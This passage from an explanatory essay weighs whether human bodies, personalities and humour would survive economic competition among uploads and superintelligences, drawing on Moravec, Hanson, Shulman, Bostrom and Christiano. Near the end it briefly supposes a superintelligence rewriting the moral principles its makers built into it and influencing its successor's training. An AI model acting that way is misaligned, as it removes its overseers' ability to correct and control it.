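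Nobody has measured *s* for affection, humour or a simulated body in an economy of superintelligences, so any timetable calculated from the formula depends on a separate estimate of the handicap.

### Minds that people copy and design

Natural selection acts on variation that arises from copying errors. *The fundamental units, processes and patterns of evolution* describes evolution, by selection and by random drift, as a necessary consequence of error-prone replication. Computers, however, can check a copy against the original and reject it if a single digit differs. Bostrom assumes that copies of an upload would be identical to the original.

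Error-checked copying would largely stop the slow decay that ruined unused abilities in the fast-mutating bacteria. If Ana's sense of humour took no extra computation, it could last in her copies for a million generations without being used. But exact copying would not protect a trait that slowed her down. If the population already contained streamlined uploads, their copies would inherit every gain in efficiency, and the formula would apply as before.

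New variation could still arise after copying. Two copies of Ana made on Monday would start out the same, but they would have different experiences, and one might become more ruthless at work. If an employer copied the ruthless one on Friday, the new copies would inherit what she had learned that week, whereas a bacterium can't pass on most of what happens to it during its life. An employer who always used Monday's file would keep the original personality.

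Designers can also look ahead. Selection cannot preserve a cave fish's eyes in case its descendants return to the river, but an engineer could keep an ability that uses a lot of resources because it might be needed in ten years. The same foresight could speed up the loss of human traits. Instead of waiting for a lucky deletion, an engineer might test the change on a spare copy and then remove the whole of a simulated body at once.

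Deliberate design may weaken the protection that useless traits get from their connections to useful ones. An engineer could try to improve glucose uptake without also improving the uptake of other sugars. Separating traits might be harder in a mind. Bostrom allows that a mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and that both might have to fit the part that makes decisions. If so, removing affection could damage judgement as well. But he sees no compelling reason to be confident that the parts must fit together this way, because human-type minds may be the best design only under the constraints of human neurons.

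Finally, people can choose which variants to make, and could adopt policies that change which ones grow fastest. The RNA in Spiegelman's tubes could do neither, but the researchers kept frozen samples from every stage and could grow any of them again. An upload's owner could likewise store an earlier version that still had a body and traits such as a bad temper, and run it whenever spare hardware was available.

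## Would a human body or brain be an advantage or a cost?

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec suggests how large a handicap an upload's simulated body might be. He estimates that a human mind would fit in less than 10^15 bits of storage, or about 125 terabytes. If a body and its surroundings took a thousand times more, the whole person would need about 10^18 bits. An equally clever AI without a body could store about a thousand copies of itself in the same space. Few advantages in skill would make up for that difference, so it matters a lot whether the factor of a thousand is right.

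### The price of a simulated body

*The Senses Have no Future* (Moravec, 1997) estimates the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina. The retina detects edges and movement in about a million small regions of the visual field, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 operations to do this once for one region, so matching the retina takes a billion operations a second. The brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume. Moravec multiplies by 10,000 as a compromise, which gives 10^13 operations a second, and infers that storing a brain would take under 10^15 bits.

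Counting synapses gives a similar answer. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, multiplies the brain's 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses by 4.7 bits each and gets 59 to 590 terabytes. The estimate leaves out some properties of a synapse, such as how likely it is to release its chemical signal.

Moravec gives no such reasoning for the body. He introduces the factor of a thousand with the word "if", and repeats it in 1997 without support. He also counts a separate world for each person, so his city of a million people takes a million times the storage of one person, although the inhabitants could share the same streets.

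The figure of 10^18 bits looks high compared with what the senses deliver. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister of about 10^9 bits a second for all the human senses together. At that rate, 10^18 bits would hold a raw recording of about 32 years of sensation. A simulation only has to produce the present moment and store enough to keep the world consistent, so it should need much less.

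Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated more carefully how much computing a simulated body would need in their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation. They distinguish an adequate body, which lets the emulation function and act, from a convincing one, which feels almost or exactly like the original. By then, a model with 200 rigid bones already ran on an ordinary workstation. Realistic muscles would take around 10^14 operations a second, and convincing surroundings would take several times that, mostly for vision.

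Sandberg and Bostrom say that simulating the surroundings would take a minuscule fraction of the computation needed for the brain. That is true only if an emulation has to reproduce the brain in detail. The table assumes that simulating a body and its surroundings together takes 5 × 10^14 operations a second. Its first row uses a later version of Moravec's retina estimate, which is ten times the 1997 figure.

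| Basis of the estimate | Operations a second for the brain | Cost of body and surroundings, relative to the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's comparison with the retina | 10^14 | 5 times as much |
| Every neuron as a simple unit that fires | 10^18 | 0.05% |
| Every neuron in thousands of electrical compartments | 10^22 | 0.000005% |

If the retina comparison is right, Ana, the uploaded nurse, would need about six times as much computation with a convincing body as without one. If the emulation has to simulate individual neurons, it needs so much computation that the body adds almost nothing, and her main handicap is her brain. An AI built from scratch might do her job with 10^14 operations a second, while Ana would need 10,000 times as many even without a body.

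These figures are for processing, while Moravec's are for storage, which may matter more. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory and the connections between chips, rather than speed, as the main hardware obstacles to simulating a mammal's brain. A single modern chip is fast enough to simulate a mouse brain but has less than a third of the memory needed. As with processing, the body's share of the total looks smaller if the brain needs more detail. Sandberg and Bostrom put the storage for a neuron-by-neuron emulation at 8,000 terabytes. Moravec's 10^18 bits would be about 16 times that, rather than a thousand times.

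The less a body costs, the more slowly selection removes uploads that have one. Suppose that uploads with and without bodies earn the same and spend everything on making copies, and that those without bodies grow by 3% a year. If a body makes each copy about a thousand times as expensive, the share of uploads with bodies falls from 99% to 1% in about 300 years. If a body adds only a thousandth to the cost, the same fall takes about 300,000 years. But in a crowded market, where earnings barely cover the upkeep of a bodiless mind, an upload with a body could not afford even the extra thousandth.

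She could use less computation by simulating only the details she notices, as Moravec suggests. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, people accept a 20% change in an object's length when they are not paying direct attention to it, and 3% when they are. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour carries only about ten bits a second, though other researchers dispute the figure.

A simulated body that handled only ten bits a second would still be a poor one. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the ten-bit estimate includes only information that changes the outcome of a task. For typing, that includes which key someone presses but not small differences in how hard they press it. With such a body, Ana could write letters but wouldn't feel the keyboard. The simulation would also have to be ready for whatever she decided to look at next.

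Moravec also complained that a human mind loses time turning data into objects it can picture and then back into abstractions. A cheap body doesn't remove that delay. Ana could keep a body and let a program process the figures and give her the result, much as an accountant uses a spreadsheet. But the program would then be doing most of the work she is paid for.

### Can an upload do without a body?

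Moravec doubts that a human mind could do without a body, because people hallucinate in sensory deprivation tanks. He compares the deprived brain to a television tuned to an empty channel. The brain amplifies its input to find a signal and reads more and more into the noise. He thinks a simulated body would supply the missing signal. A Gizmodo article written with Sandberg's help likewise predicts that a virtual body would be enough if it performed the critical functions of a real one, but warns that it is hard to know which features to reproduce.

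The tank is weaker evidence than it seems, because a person floating in one still has a heartbeat, a digestive system and normal hormones, and has lost mainly information from outside. The hallucinations suggest that a human brain needs varied input, but they don't show that the input has to come from arms and legs. An upload might stay sane on some other steady stream of sensation. Sandberg and Bostrom think a person might adapt to merely adequate surroundings, but would probably find them confining.

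Even if uploads need a body, that need isn't a competitive advantage. Moravec calls the simulated body "life support" for a human mind, and an AI that was never human would not have to devote resources to one.

In *The Senses Have no Future* he goes further and argues that the senses will become obsolete. They evolved to help our ancestors notice brief opportunities and dangers in the wild. As more of life becomes an exchange of information, he thinks they turn into liabilities, "demanding entertainment rather than providing useful services". He imagines someone with artificial eyes and an artificial visual cortex reading a computer screen, and says it would be far better to skip the picture and put the message directly into the thinking parts of the brain.

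This argument assumes that someone has already brought the world under control. Moravec's robots have limbs and sense organs while they compete for territory in space, and only later convert them into more computing hardware. He expects pure computation to win eventually, even at the frontier. But a network that fills the solar system would still have hardware that can overheat, wear out or come under attack. Its residents would have reason to keep thermometers, cameras and repair robots to detect and fix these problems, but little reason to keep human sense organs.

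### The brain's power bill

A living brain has an advantage over present computers in energy efficiency. It runs on about 20 watts, while a single AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 draws hundreds. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the brain roughly 30 to 3,000 times ahead of current AI hardware in computation per joule. The brain remains ahead despite ten years of rapid progress in chips.

The size of the brain's lead in energy efficiency depends on what counts as one operation. Olin-Ammentorp counts signals crossing synapses and estimates 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in the comparison fall below the lower figure, but some that use low-precision numbers reach it, and the gap could close within a decade. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) assumes the brain performs 10^18 operations a second on about 25 watts, which would put its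 efficiency at more than a thousand times Olin-Ammentorp's upper figure.

Employers pay for results rather than operations, and measured by results, the brain has already lost some of its energy advantage. A person speaks about 200 words a minute, which at 20 watts comes to 6 joules a word. Olin-Ammentorp found that language models on standard AI chips used less, because they serve many users at once. Fetching a model's parameters from memory takes a lot of energy, but one fetch can serve a large batch of requests. A brain is efficient even with one conversation at a time. It also stores 200 to 2,000 times as much information as the chip with the most memory among the 170.

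Brains also take little energy to train. Olin-Ammentorp includes the whole body in the estimate, at about 100 watts, because the body helps gather the information a person learns from. At that rate, 25 years of life take about as much energy as training a language model with 10 billion parameters, while the largest models have over a trillion. However, this comparison favors the brain because it ignores copying. A company can train a model once and copy it a million times, while every child has to learn to talk from the beginning.

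On present hardware, an upload would probably lose the brain's energy advantage, because a less efficient computer would have to reproduce the brain's complexity. On a chip that performs 3.5 trillion operations per joule, Sandberg and Bostrom's neuron-by-neuron emulation would draw about 290 kilowatts, some 14,000 times as much as the brain it copied. This comparison is rough because it treats a chip's simplest operations as equal to those in the emulation.

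If energy were the main cost, living neurons would have a good chance of competing with uploads, and some chance of competing with AI built from scratch. But this would not protect the human body, because about four-fifths of its 100 watts go to organs other than the brain, and a firm that wanted cheap neurons could grow them without the person. In 2022, researchers at the Australian company Cortical Labs and their collaborators reported that human and mouse neurons growing on a chip had become better at the video game Pong. If cultures like these became competitive hardware, human cells would survive in the economy without a human body or personality.

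The brain's lead in energy efficiency may not be permanent either. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the physical limit for erasing bits at room temperature at about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule. Even if each useful operation erased a thousand bits, a computer at that limit would perform 70 times as many operations per joule as the paper's upper estimate for the brain. It is not yet known whether engineers can get anywhere near the limit.

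### Repair

Living tissue also maintains itself. Olin-Ammentorp describes how neurons can return to their usual level of activity after damage or a change in their inputs. A brain can work for eighty years without an engineer to repair it, which would be useful on a long voyage or anywhere else where replacement chips are hard to get.

But a living brain doesn't last indefinitely. Moravec expects that even a brain in ideal conditions, with machines in place of its body, would eventually begin to fail, and that its owner would gradually replace the grey matter with electronics. Ana is software, so somebody can move her to new hardware when the old hardware breaks, but only if new hardware is available. A colony that had lost its factories might therefore do better with living brains. It might do better still with machines that could rebuild their own parts, if anyone had built them.

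### Thought and consciousness in a living body

Embodied cognition is the view that thinking depends on the body as well as the brain. For example, Sandberg and Bostrom describe movement as a loop in which nerve signals drive the muscles, the body's mechanics shape the motion, and the senses provide feedback. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* suggests that much of the complexity of behaviour may lie in the structure of the body and its surroundings. Hormones can also shift a network of neurons from one pattern of firing to another. Zanichelli and colleagues' standard for a minimal brain emulation includes nearly all the neurons in the body, not only those in the head.

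This is good evidence that a human brain works best with something like a human body, and Ana might be unwise to delete hers. The bolder claim that every mind needs a body is hard to reconcile with language models, which hold conversations and write code without one. Olin-Ammentorp argues that to work well outside data centres, AI will have to react quickly and keep learning in unpredictable physical surroundings. A robot on wheels could give it that contact with the world without a human body.

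Living things can stay useful for some tasks long after machines have overtaken them at others. Olin-Ammentorp's example is the carrier pigeon, which could deliver one small parcel from place to place when aeroplanes could not, until engineers developed drones. Human hands may likewise stay useful until somebody builds a cheaper robot that can do the same work.

Some theories connect biology with consciousness rather than ability. The philosopher John Searle argued that consciousness depends on the brain's specific causal powers, so simulating a brain would no more produce a mind than simulating a stomach would digest a pizza. The neuroscientist Anil Seth links consciousness to the way a living creature regulates its body to stay alive. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness less to life than to a system's physical structure of cause and effect. This would rule out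 consciousness in an ordinary digital computer, whatever program it ran, but perhaps not in a chip with brain-like wiring.

None of these theories of consciousness requires a human body. Searle's allows for a brain in a vat, or another material with the same causal powers. A dog's body would meet Seth's condition just as a human body does, and Tononi's theory does not require living tissue.

If Searle or Seth is right, competition may be an even greater threat to consciousness. A computer might do a conscious person's job without being conscious, and an employer who cared only about the work would have no reason to pay for living tissue. Biology would gain an advantage only if consciousness did something useful that unconscious machines could not do as cheaply, and these theories may be right about what consciousness is without showing that it does.

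### Horseshoe crabs and the value of intelligence

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, doubts that general intelligence is a good strategy over evolutionary time, which challenges the assumption so far that the more intelligent competitor tends to win. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years with little change in form, and cyanobacteria at least 2.7 billion, whereas *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. Palaeontologists list small size, a varied diet, and burrowing or living in water, but not intelligence, among the traits that helped animals survive the mass extinction 66 million years ago.

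Klotz also cites a 2016 finding that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction. They have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters. General intelligence also brings new dangers. Humans went from the first farms to the first nuclear weapons in only about 10,000 years, and no other species has invented a way to wipe itself out. Klotz thinks that even an AI with the right goals could create similar dangers, because its power to change the world might exceed its ability to predict the results.

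This argument has several weaknesses, most of which Klotz acknowledges. The ancient lineages that biologists can study are the ones that happened to last, 300,000 years is a short trial, and an intelligent species might be able to deflect the next asteroid. Lasting a long time is also different from outgrowing rivals, since a lineage can survive for ages as a tiny share of life on Earth, or take over the planet and then destroy itself. Superintelligences could therefore win the competition that Moravec describes and still die out.

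Even if Klotz is right, the argument doesn't favor human biology, because humans are the species whose record looks so short. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass and uses around 20% of its energy at rest, and people are large animals that breed slowly. An upload or an AI could multiply by copying, so it would avoid the burdens of pregnancy and late weaning that humans would still bear. If superintelligences destroyed themselves and wrecked the planet in the process, the most likely survivors would be organisms such as *Deinococcus radiodurans*, a bacterium that withstands radiation, drying out and vacuum.

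The horseshoe crab shows that a simple animal can survive for a very long time alongside cleverer ones that have no use for its habitat. But humans need farmland, fresh water and a fairly narrow range of temperatures, and superintelligences might want the same land for something else.

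## Would a human personality be an advantage or a cost?

An upload that deleted its simulated body would still have a human mind, with a temper, a sense of humour and people it loved. Whether these traits helped or hindered it would depend on its work, its rivals and how easily engineers could change it. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that human minds could compete, and written a book about the personalities that an economy of uploads would favour.

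### Running both kinds of software on the same machines

In *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, Hanson argues that many people confuse the quality of human thinking with the quality of the hardware it runs on when they assume that machines will eventually do almost every job better than humans. A human mind is software that for now can run only on a brain, and brains hardly improve. Other software runs on artificial hardware, which has been improving fast. So when a computer overtakes a person at some task, the reason may be better hardware rather than a better way of thinking. A fair comparison would run both kinds of software on the same machines, by uploading or otherwise transferring what a brain does.

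Hanson lists the usual reasons for expecting human-like software to lose to other software, which could lack human biases, remember more reliably, work on a larger scale, and be easier to understand and modify. But human minds have the advantage of fitting the social systems that people have built, such as language, law, firms and government. An upload could take a job at a company without anyone having to redesign the company.

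In informal polls of his Twitter followers in August 2017, Hanson found that only a quarter expected brain-like software to lose badly to the kinds of software people were already writing. Most of those who thought it would lose expected entirely new kinds of software to beat it. Hanson replies that the usual reasons for this view, such as better memory and freedom from bias, are supposed to be strengths of familiar software too, so they can't explain why a new kind would beat the familiar kinds. A new kind would also start with less investment behind it. He accepts that the winners will probably be very different from anything that exists now, but thinks human-like software is at least as likely as its known rivals to be their ancestor.

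This is a good reply to the argument that human thinking must be inefficient because brains are slow. But even on the same hardware, Ana might need 10,000 times as much computation as an AI that did her job, because an upload copies the brain's machinery along with the thinking. She would avoid this only if engineers learned to separate the two.

The polls also came before today's language models. These models learned from human writing, so they too fit human language and institutions fairly well, and human minds no longer have that advantage to themselves.

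### Hanson's hard-working uploads

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy of uploads, or "ems", that arises before anyone has built human-level AI by another route. Employers train one upload for a job and make as many copies as they need. Once engineers have scanned about 1,000 people and found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, Hanson expects competition to push almost all wages to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware. Most wages would go to copies of the thousand most productive people, who would be about as exceptional as heads of state or Olympic gold medallists.

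In the book's introduction, Hanson places the personalities of almost all these uploads near the range of human variation. They can be proud or ashamed, compassionate or cold, and they have friends, lovers and bosses. Because employers copy the most productive people, he expects uploads to be more conscientious, agreeable, extraverted and religious than people today, and more likely to be married. They might work 12 hours of each day as they experience it.

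The uploads would also be less neurotic, less sexual and less afraid of death, and probably less inclined to make art or raise children. If one became depressed or lovesick, its employer might restore a version saved before that happened.

Hanson thinks most of the human personality would survive because brains are too complex for engineers to reorganise. Engineers could make limited adjustments, but they probably couldn't remove a large human capacity and leave the rest working. He expects features to last longest if they support social interaction, embody shared standards or are common to most mammals.

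In a 2016 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan asks why employers who could copy anyone would not choose the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with hardly any personal life who serve without complaint. In a later Econlib post, he expects most uploads to be effectively slaves with little human personality. He argues that most people would not see them as human, so the law would not either.

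Hanson accepts that slavery is possible, but thinks low wages would leave an owner little to gain from it. That doesn't answer Caplan's question about which people employers would copy. Still, even a copy of the most docile workaholic alive would have a human mind, with memories of a childhood and probably of friends. To get a worker outside the human range, an employer would have to edit a copy.

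Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em* quotes the writer Scott Alexander's prediction that editing would greatly reduce uploads' sexual desire about ten minutes after the first uploads were made. He expected that stimulants would then keep them from ever wanting to think about anything except the task in front of them. In the end, he wrote, they would not fall in love at all.

Hanson replies that several of the traits Alexander expects to disappear help people work. Workers who take breaks get more done, and the gain does not seem to depend much on their motivation. A wandering mind can find hidden problems and opportunities. People who concentrate only on their immediate task often lose out to colleagues who spend more time on relationships, which love and sex can help to form. All these traits arose because they helped our ancestors compete in some earlier setting, so Hanson thinks it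 makes more sense to repair and reuse them than to start again.

Hanson's evidence, though, comes from human brains working among human colleagues. Breaks may help because brains get tired, but an employer of uploads could replace a tired worker with a rested copy. Charm is useful at work only if colleagues respond to it. Hanson says he offers no long-term assurances. The era he describes may last only a year or two, although it would feel like millennia to uploads running a thousand times as fast as a human.

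A commenter on Hanson's reply argued that even a slight improvement would be enough. If researchers produced an upload that did the same work with 10% less processing power, they could license it to a whole industry and live off the fees.

The speed of the takeover would depend on wages. Suppose both kinds of upload earn the same and spend everything on making copies, and the trimmed ones double every month, as Hanson's economy does. The untrimmed ones would then take about 11 years to fall from 99% of the population to 1%, much longer than Hanson's era lasts. But if wages covered only a trimmed upload's hardware, the untrimmed ones would go broke almost at once.

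### Shulman's loyal copies

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, predicts that if uploads could be deleted as freely as they were copied, competition would favour superorganisms. These are groups of related uploads whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

People work much better at some times than at others, because they get tired, bored or distracted. A group of Anas could save her state regularly and look for the one in which she worked best, perhaps on a morning after a good night's sleep. Whenever a short job came in, the group would start a copy from that saved state, let it finish the work, delete it and give the hardware to another fresh copy. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The group could also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies,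 use the best performer as the template for the next generation and delete the others.

A version of Ana who wanted to go on living would try to escape, while one who cared more about the group would cooperate. In a market where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest gain in productivity would let the loyal groups outbid everyone else.

The main trait that selection removes in this account is concern for one's own survival as a separate individual. Shulman suggests that some people may already have little of it. He cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies.

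Someone with the first view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting a night out. But the survey question concerned a person with one successor, and Shulman acknowledges that it did not cover dying while other copies of the same original lived on. He adds that a person could fear death and still accept it. A soldier who would die once for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects.

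Keeping the copies loyal could help preserve the rest of Ana's personality. To stop them from growing apart, a superorganism would delete each copy after a limited time and start again from the saved state. If the saved Ana loved her brother, every copy would love him too, even if none ran long enough to contact him.

But Shulman doesn't expect the template to stay the same. A group that fell behind its rivals might be unable to pay for its hardware, so every group would be under pressure to experiment with the software. Some changes might make the uploads more productive but also more likely to go mad or change their values. Over time, these changes could produce a population that earlier generations of humans and uploads would consider "utterly devoid of value".

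Hanson doubts that the benefits of this much loyalty would outweigh its drawbacks. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that copies doing different jobs would learn different things, and that there might be no easy way to merge what they learned into one template. The upload that was best on average could be much worse at each job than a specialist. Evolution has already adapted people to loyal teams, so making them more loyal might reduce other qualities, such as mental agility.

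Hanson also thinks ordinary contracts and property rights could achieve most of the gains. Before being copied, Ana could agree that each copy would run only as long as it earned enough to cover its costs. He expects some selection for people who would accept such terms peacefully, but much less than a superorganism would need. His uploads therefore keep more of their self-interest than Shulman's do. Both still expect successful uploads to mind deletion much less than people today mind death.

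### Humour and art as signals

A trait that doesn't improve an upload's work might still help the upload get hired or find allies. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom considers whether humour, play and art could survive as costly signals of qualities that are hard to observe directly. The standard example is the peacock's tail. Only a fit bird can grow and carry such a large one, so peahens that prefer large tails tend to get fit mates. Similarly, a clever joke may be evidence of a quick mind, and a lavish party of wealth. If future minds needed to prove such qualities to one another, play might persist because it took time and resources. Bostrom extends this hope to consciousness.

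He then gives reasons for doubt. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, but uploads would reproduce by copying themselves. Future minds might also have better ways to prove their qualities. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on designer suits, and an auditing firm might inspect a mind and certify its abilities. The certificate would be hard to fake but easy for an honest mind to obtain.

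Bostrom's remaining doubt is whether costly signals, even if they survived, would be worth having for their own sake. He wonders whether they would be more like the nightingale's song or the toad's croak. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth. Future minds might compete in equally wasteful ways that gave nobody any pleasure.

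Asexual copying seems the least serious of these problems for humour and art, because people joke with friends and colleagues as well as potential partners. Hanson expects uploads to still want romance when they no longer need sex to reproduce.

Auditing is a bigger threat, because an employer that has already hired a million copies of Ana knows how well she works and doesn't need to judge her by her wit. Hanson expects uploads to show off less than people do now, partly because they are poorer and partly because they know one another better. But he leaves room for some display. All the copies of one person could pay a young copy to do something impressive, such as write a symphony, and the older ones could then boast about it.

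Auditors might struggle to assess qualities that only show under pressure, such as loyalty when someone offers a bribe. Shulman proposes psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. If these methods worked badly, uploads might still rely on costly displays to win one another's trust. But the most convincing display of loyalty could be a large deposit of money, which would not help preserve humour or art.

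### Traits that an AI inherits from its makers

An AI that was never a person could still have human traits because of how its makers built it. In *Alien minds*, Schneider (2015) discusses how superintelligent aliens might think and singles out biologically inspired superintelligences, which are designed by reverse-engineering the brains of the species that created them. Humans might build superintelligence the same way.

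A summary on the blog Conscious Entities lists five features that Schneider tentatively expects:

- The structure of the original species' brain would give clues to how the superintelligence thinks.
- It might recognise an object from any viewpoint.
- Its thoughts would have a language-like form, in which simple ideas combine into complex ones.
- It might have one or more global workspaces, which make information available to many specialised processes at once.
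- Researchers could understand its thinking by breaking it down into separate functions.

The blogger objects that any very intelligent mind could surely recognise objects from different angles and combine ideas. If so, these abilities would be poor evidence of a biological origin. The blogger also doubts that such a mind would have an identity like ours, since it could split, copy itself and merge with others. The list covers how a mind handles information, so a superintelligence could have all five features without any of the humour, affection or grief of a human personality.

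Language models have inherited something closer to a personality. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across everything one speaker writes, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have a single persona.

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text in a huge collection of mostly human writing. If it can infer that a writer is a sarcastic surgeon, it can predict her next sentence better. Marks, Lindsey and Olah proposed the persona selection model in 2026, and *R²A* (2026) describes it. On this account, pretraining teaches the language model to simulate many personas, and later training and the conversation itself shape which one it expresses. Developers use this later training, called post-training, to bring out and refine a helpful assistant.

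There is some evidence that the traits come from pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studies persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to particular traits. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a trait by shifting the model's activity along its vector. The study found vectors for four traits within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3's pretraining, and these vectors remained largely effective at steering the finished assistant. Post-training changed how the traits were expressed but did not erase the vectors.

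*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar result for emotion. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, worked as well on models fresh from pretraining as on models that had also learned to follow instructions. Post-training rearranged the information about emotion but did not create it.

Neither result shows that a language model has feelings. A con artist can recognise grief without sharing it, and a model needs information about emotions to predict what a grieving character will say. The results suggest that AI can acquire much of what it needs to imitate human personality without anyone designing it in. But *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes the view that the assistant is made from fragments of many speakers' personas. On that view, it would preserve no particular person.

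### Would inherited traits last?

Developers are already looking for ways to remove some personas from models. According to *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026), a model may rarely show a persona under its default instructions and still express it strongly when a prompt asks for it. The paper proposes a method meant to make a chosen persona hard to bring out even on request. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* warns that an assistant with a mix of inherited values may value things nobody intended. These researchers have reasons to change a model's personality even if the change brings no competitive advantage.

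Competition alone might remove an AI's friendliness very slowly, because a friendly manner adds little to the cost of running it. The same network can express many personas, and a kind answer may be only a few words longer than a curt one. But replacing a persona may also cost little. A company might keep its assistant friendly while customers liked it, then switch to a blunter one when most of its customers were other machines.

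Engineers may also reuse an inherited mechanism for a new purpose. A commenter on *Can Human-Like Software Win?* noted that this happened when single-celled organisms evolved into animals and plants. Single cells turn genes on and off in response to their surroundings, for example to digest lactose when it is present. Multicellular bodies use the same mechanisms to produce different types of cell. Similarly, what an AI learned about heartbreak from novels might one day help it predict which customers were about to cancel a subscription, even if nothing like human love survived in the AI.

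A superintelligence could make such changes to itself. Schneider warns in *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (Nautilus, 2020) that it could rewrite any moral principles its makers had programmed into it. Presumably it could rewrite its sense of humour too. Even if it valued humour too much to do so, engineers could build the next AI from scratch and train it on different data. The older AI's attachment to humour would then matter only if it had some influence over its successor's training.

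## Can human traits survive competition without giving an advantage?

According to the evolutionary-advantage argument, a simulated body, a sense of humour and a love of one's family will disappear if they use more resources than they bring in and superintelligences never stop competing. But people who keep these traits could fall behind without dying out. They can sometimes put off using the resources until doing so no longer harms them, and some may own enough to live on without having to outcompete anyone.

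### Dying out and falling behind

Bostrom points out that "outcompeted" can mean two things. The fitter agents might gradually acquire everything the eudaemonic agents own, until the eudaemonic agents run out of resources and die. This is what usually happens when one kind of organism outcompetes another. Or the eudaemonic agents might live on indefinitely, perhaps without their numbers falling, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth keeps shrinking.

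He considers falling behind a disaster too, because of the lost opportunity. The fitter agents would spread and use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. If ten billion people lived happily on Earth while unconscious machines took every other galaxy, the people on Earth might lose nothing, but the vastly greater number of happy lives those galaxies could have supported would never exist.

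The comparison with a fire holds only if the resources would otherwise have gone to eudaemonic agents. Later in the same paper, Bostrom allows that non-eudaemonic agents could do more good than harm if they increased total resources. His example is robots that own property but feel nothing. Suppose eudaemonic agents alone could build an economy of 100 units, and that with robots the economy reaches a million units, of which the eudaemonic agents own 1%. They then have 10,000 units, a hundred times as much as they could have built alone. They are worse off only compared with a future in which they own the whole million, which they might have had no way of reaching.

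A shrinking share is therefore bad only if the newcomers take resources that eudaemonic agents would otherwise have reached. Bostrom expects this to happen in space, where the more efficient colonisers would arrive first.

### Copying the winner's strategy

People who value human traits might avoid falling behind if they competed exactly as their rivals did and spent resources on the traits later. This is called strategy-stealing, after an argument in the mathematics of games. If the second player at noughts and crosses had a method that always won, the first player could put a cross anywhere, ignore it, and use the same method as though playing second. An extra cross never does any harm, so the first player would always win too. The two players can't both win, so the second player has no such method.

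The AI researcher Paul Christiano applied the idea to the long-term future. He treats the contest for influence, as a crude approximation, as a symmetrical game in which any move that gains power for one group would gain as much for another group of the same size. If people who care about human traits start with 10% of the world's resources, they should be able to finish with about 10%. They would need capable AIs to compete on their behalf, and the AIs would have to collect things useful for almost any purpose, such as energy and computers.

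The standard rival in these discussions is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It builds factories, pays for defences and makes alliances so that it can eventually turn everything it owns into paperclips. An AI working for Ana, the uploaded nurse, could use the same methods and give her the proceeds at the end. Ana might spend the entire contest as a file in storage. Her humour and her love for her brother would survive without giving anybody an advantage, as long as the AI kept its agreement with her.

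Christiano accepts that people who care less about the distant future than their rivals do will end up with less influence over it. He regards this as a one-time loss, because the impatient use up part of their share early and everyone else can still keep pace. A critic replied that even a one-time loss could waste much of the future's potential value. The critic also doubted that people could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand, since an AI that deferred to their judgement would repeat their mistakes, and one that didn't would have to be trustworthy. Christiano answers that an AI could gain influence for people and leave them in control of that influence without their having to understand the strategy.

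### Happiness as cargo

Shulman (2012), in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, imagines two civilisations that begin to colonise space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can compete with the Locusts by sending out probes that are almost exactly as fast and waiting to create happy lives until there is nowhere left to go.

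Each probe would copy itself at every stop, and would need an AI and a library of astronomy and engineering, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a million terabytes). Instructions to create happy lives at the end might add one part in a billion to the data. Since the engines, fuel and shielding would weigh far more than the data, Shulman suggests that the instructions might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Meteorite impacts and uneven gaps between stars would matter more than this delay.

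The race to claim galaxies has to end, because the universe is expanding and galaxies more than a few billion light-years away are receding too fast for anyone to catch. If there were always more galaxies to claim, even this tiny handicap would eventually be ruinous, because the faster probes would get ahead and surround the slower ones.

The conclusion depends on the cargo being so light. Suppose the Eudaimonians insisted on carrying living passengers, and this slowed them by 1%. If the two civilisations started 10 light-years apart, the Locusts would make up that distance within about 1,000 light-years and would be first to reach nearly everything beyond that point. For comparison, the Milky Way alone is roughly 100,000 light-years across.

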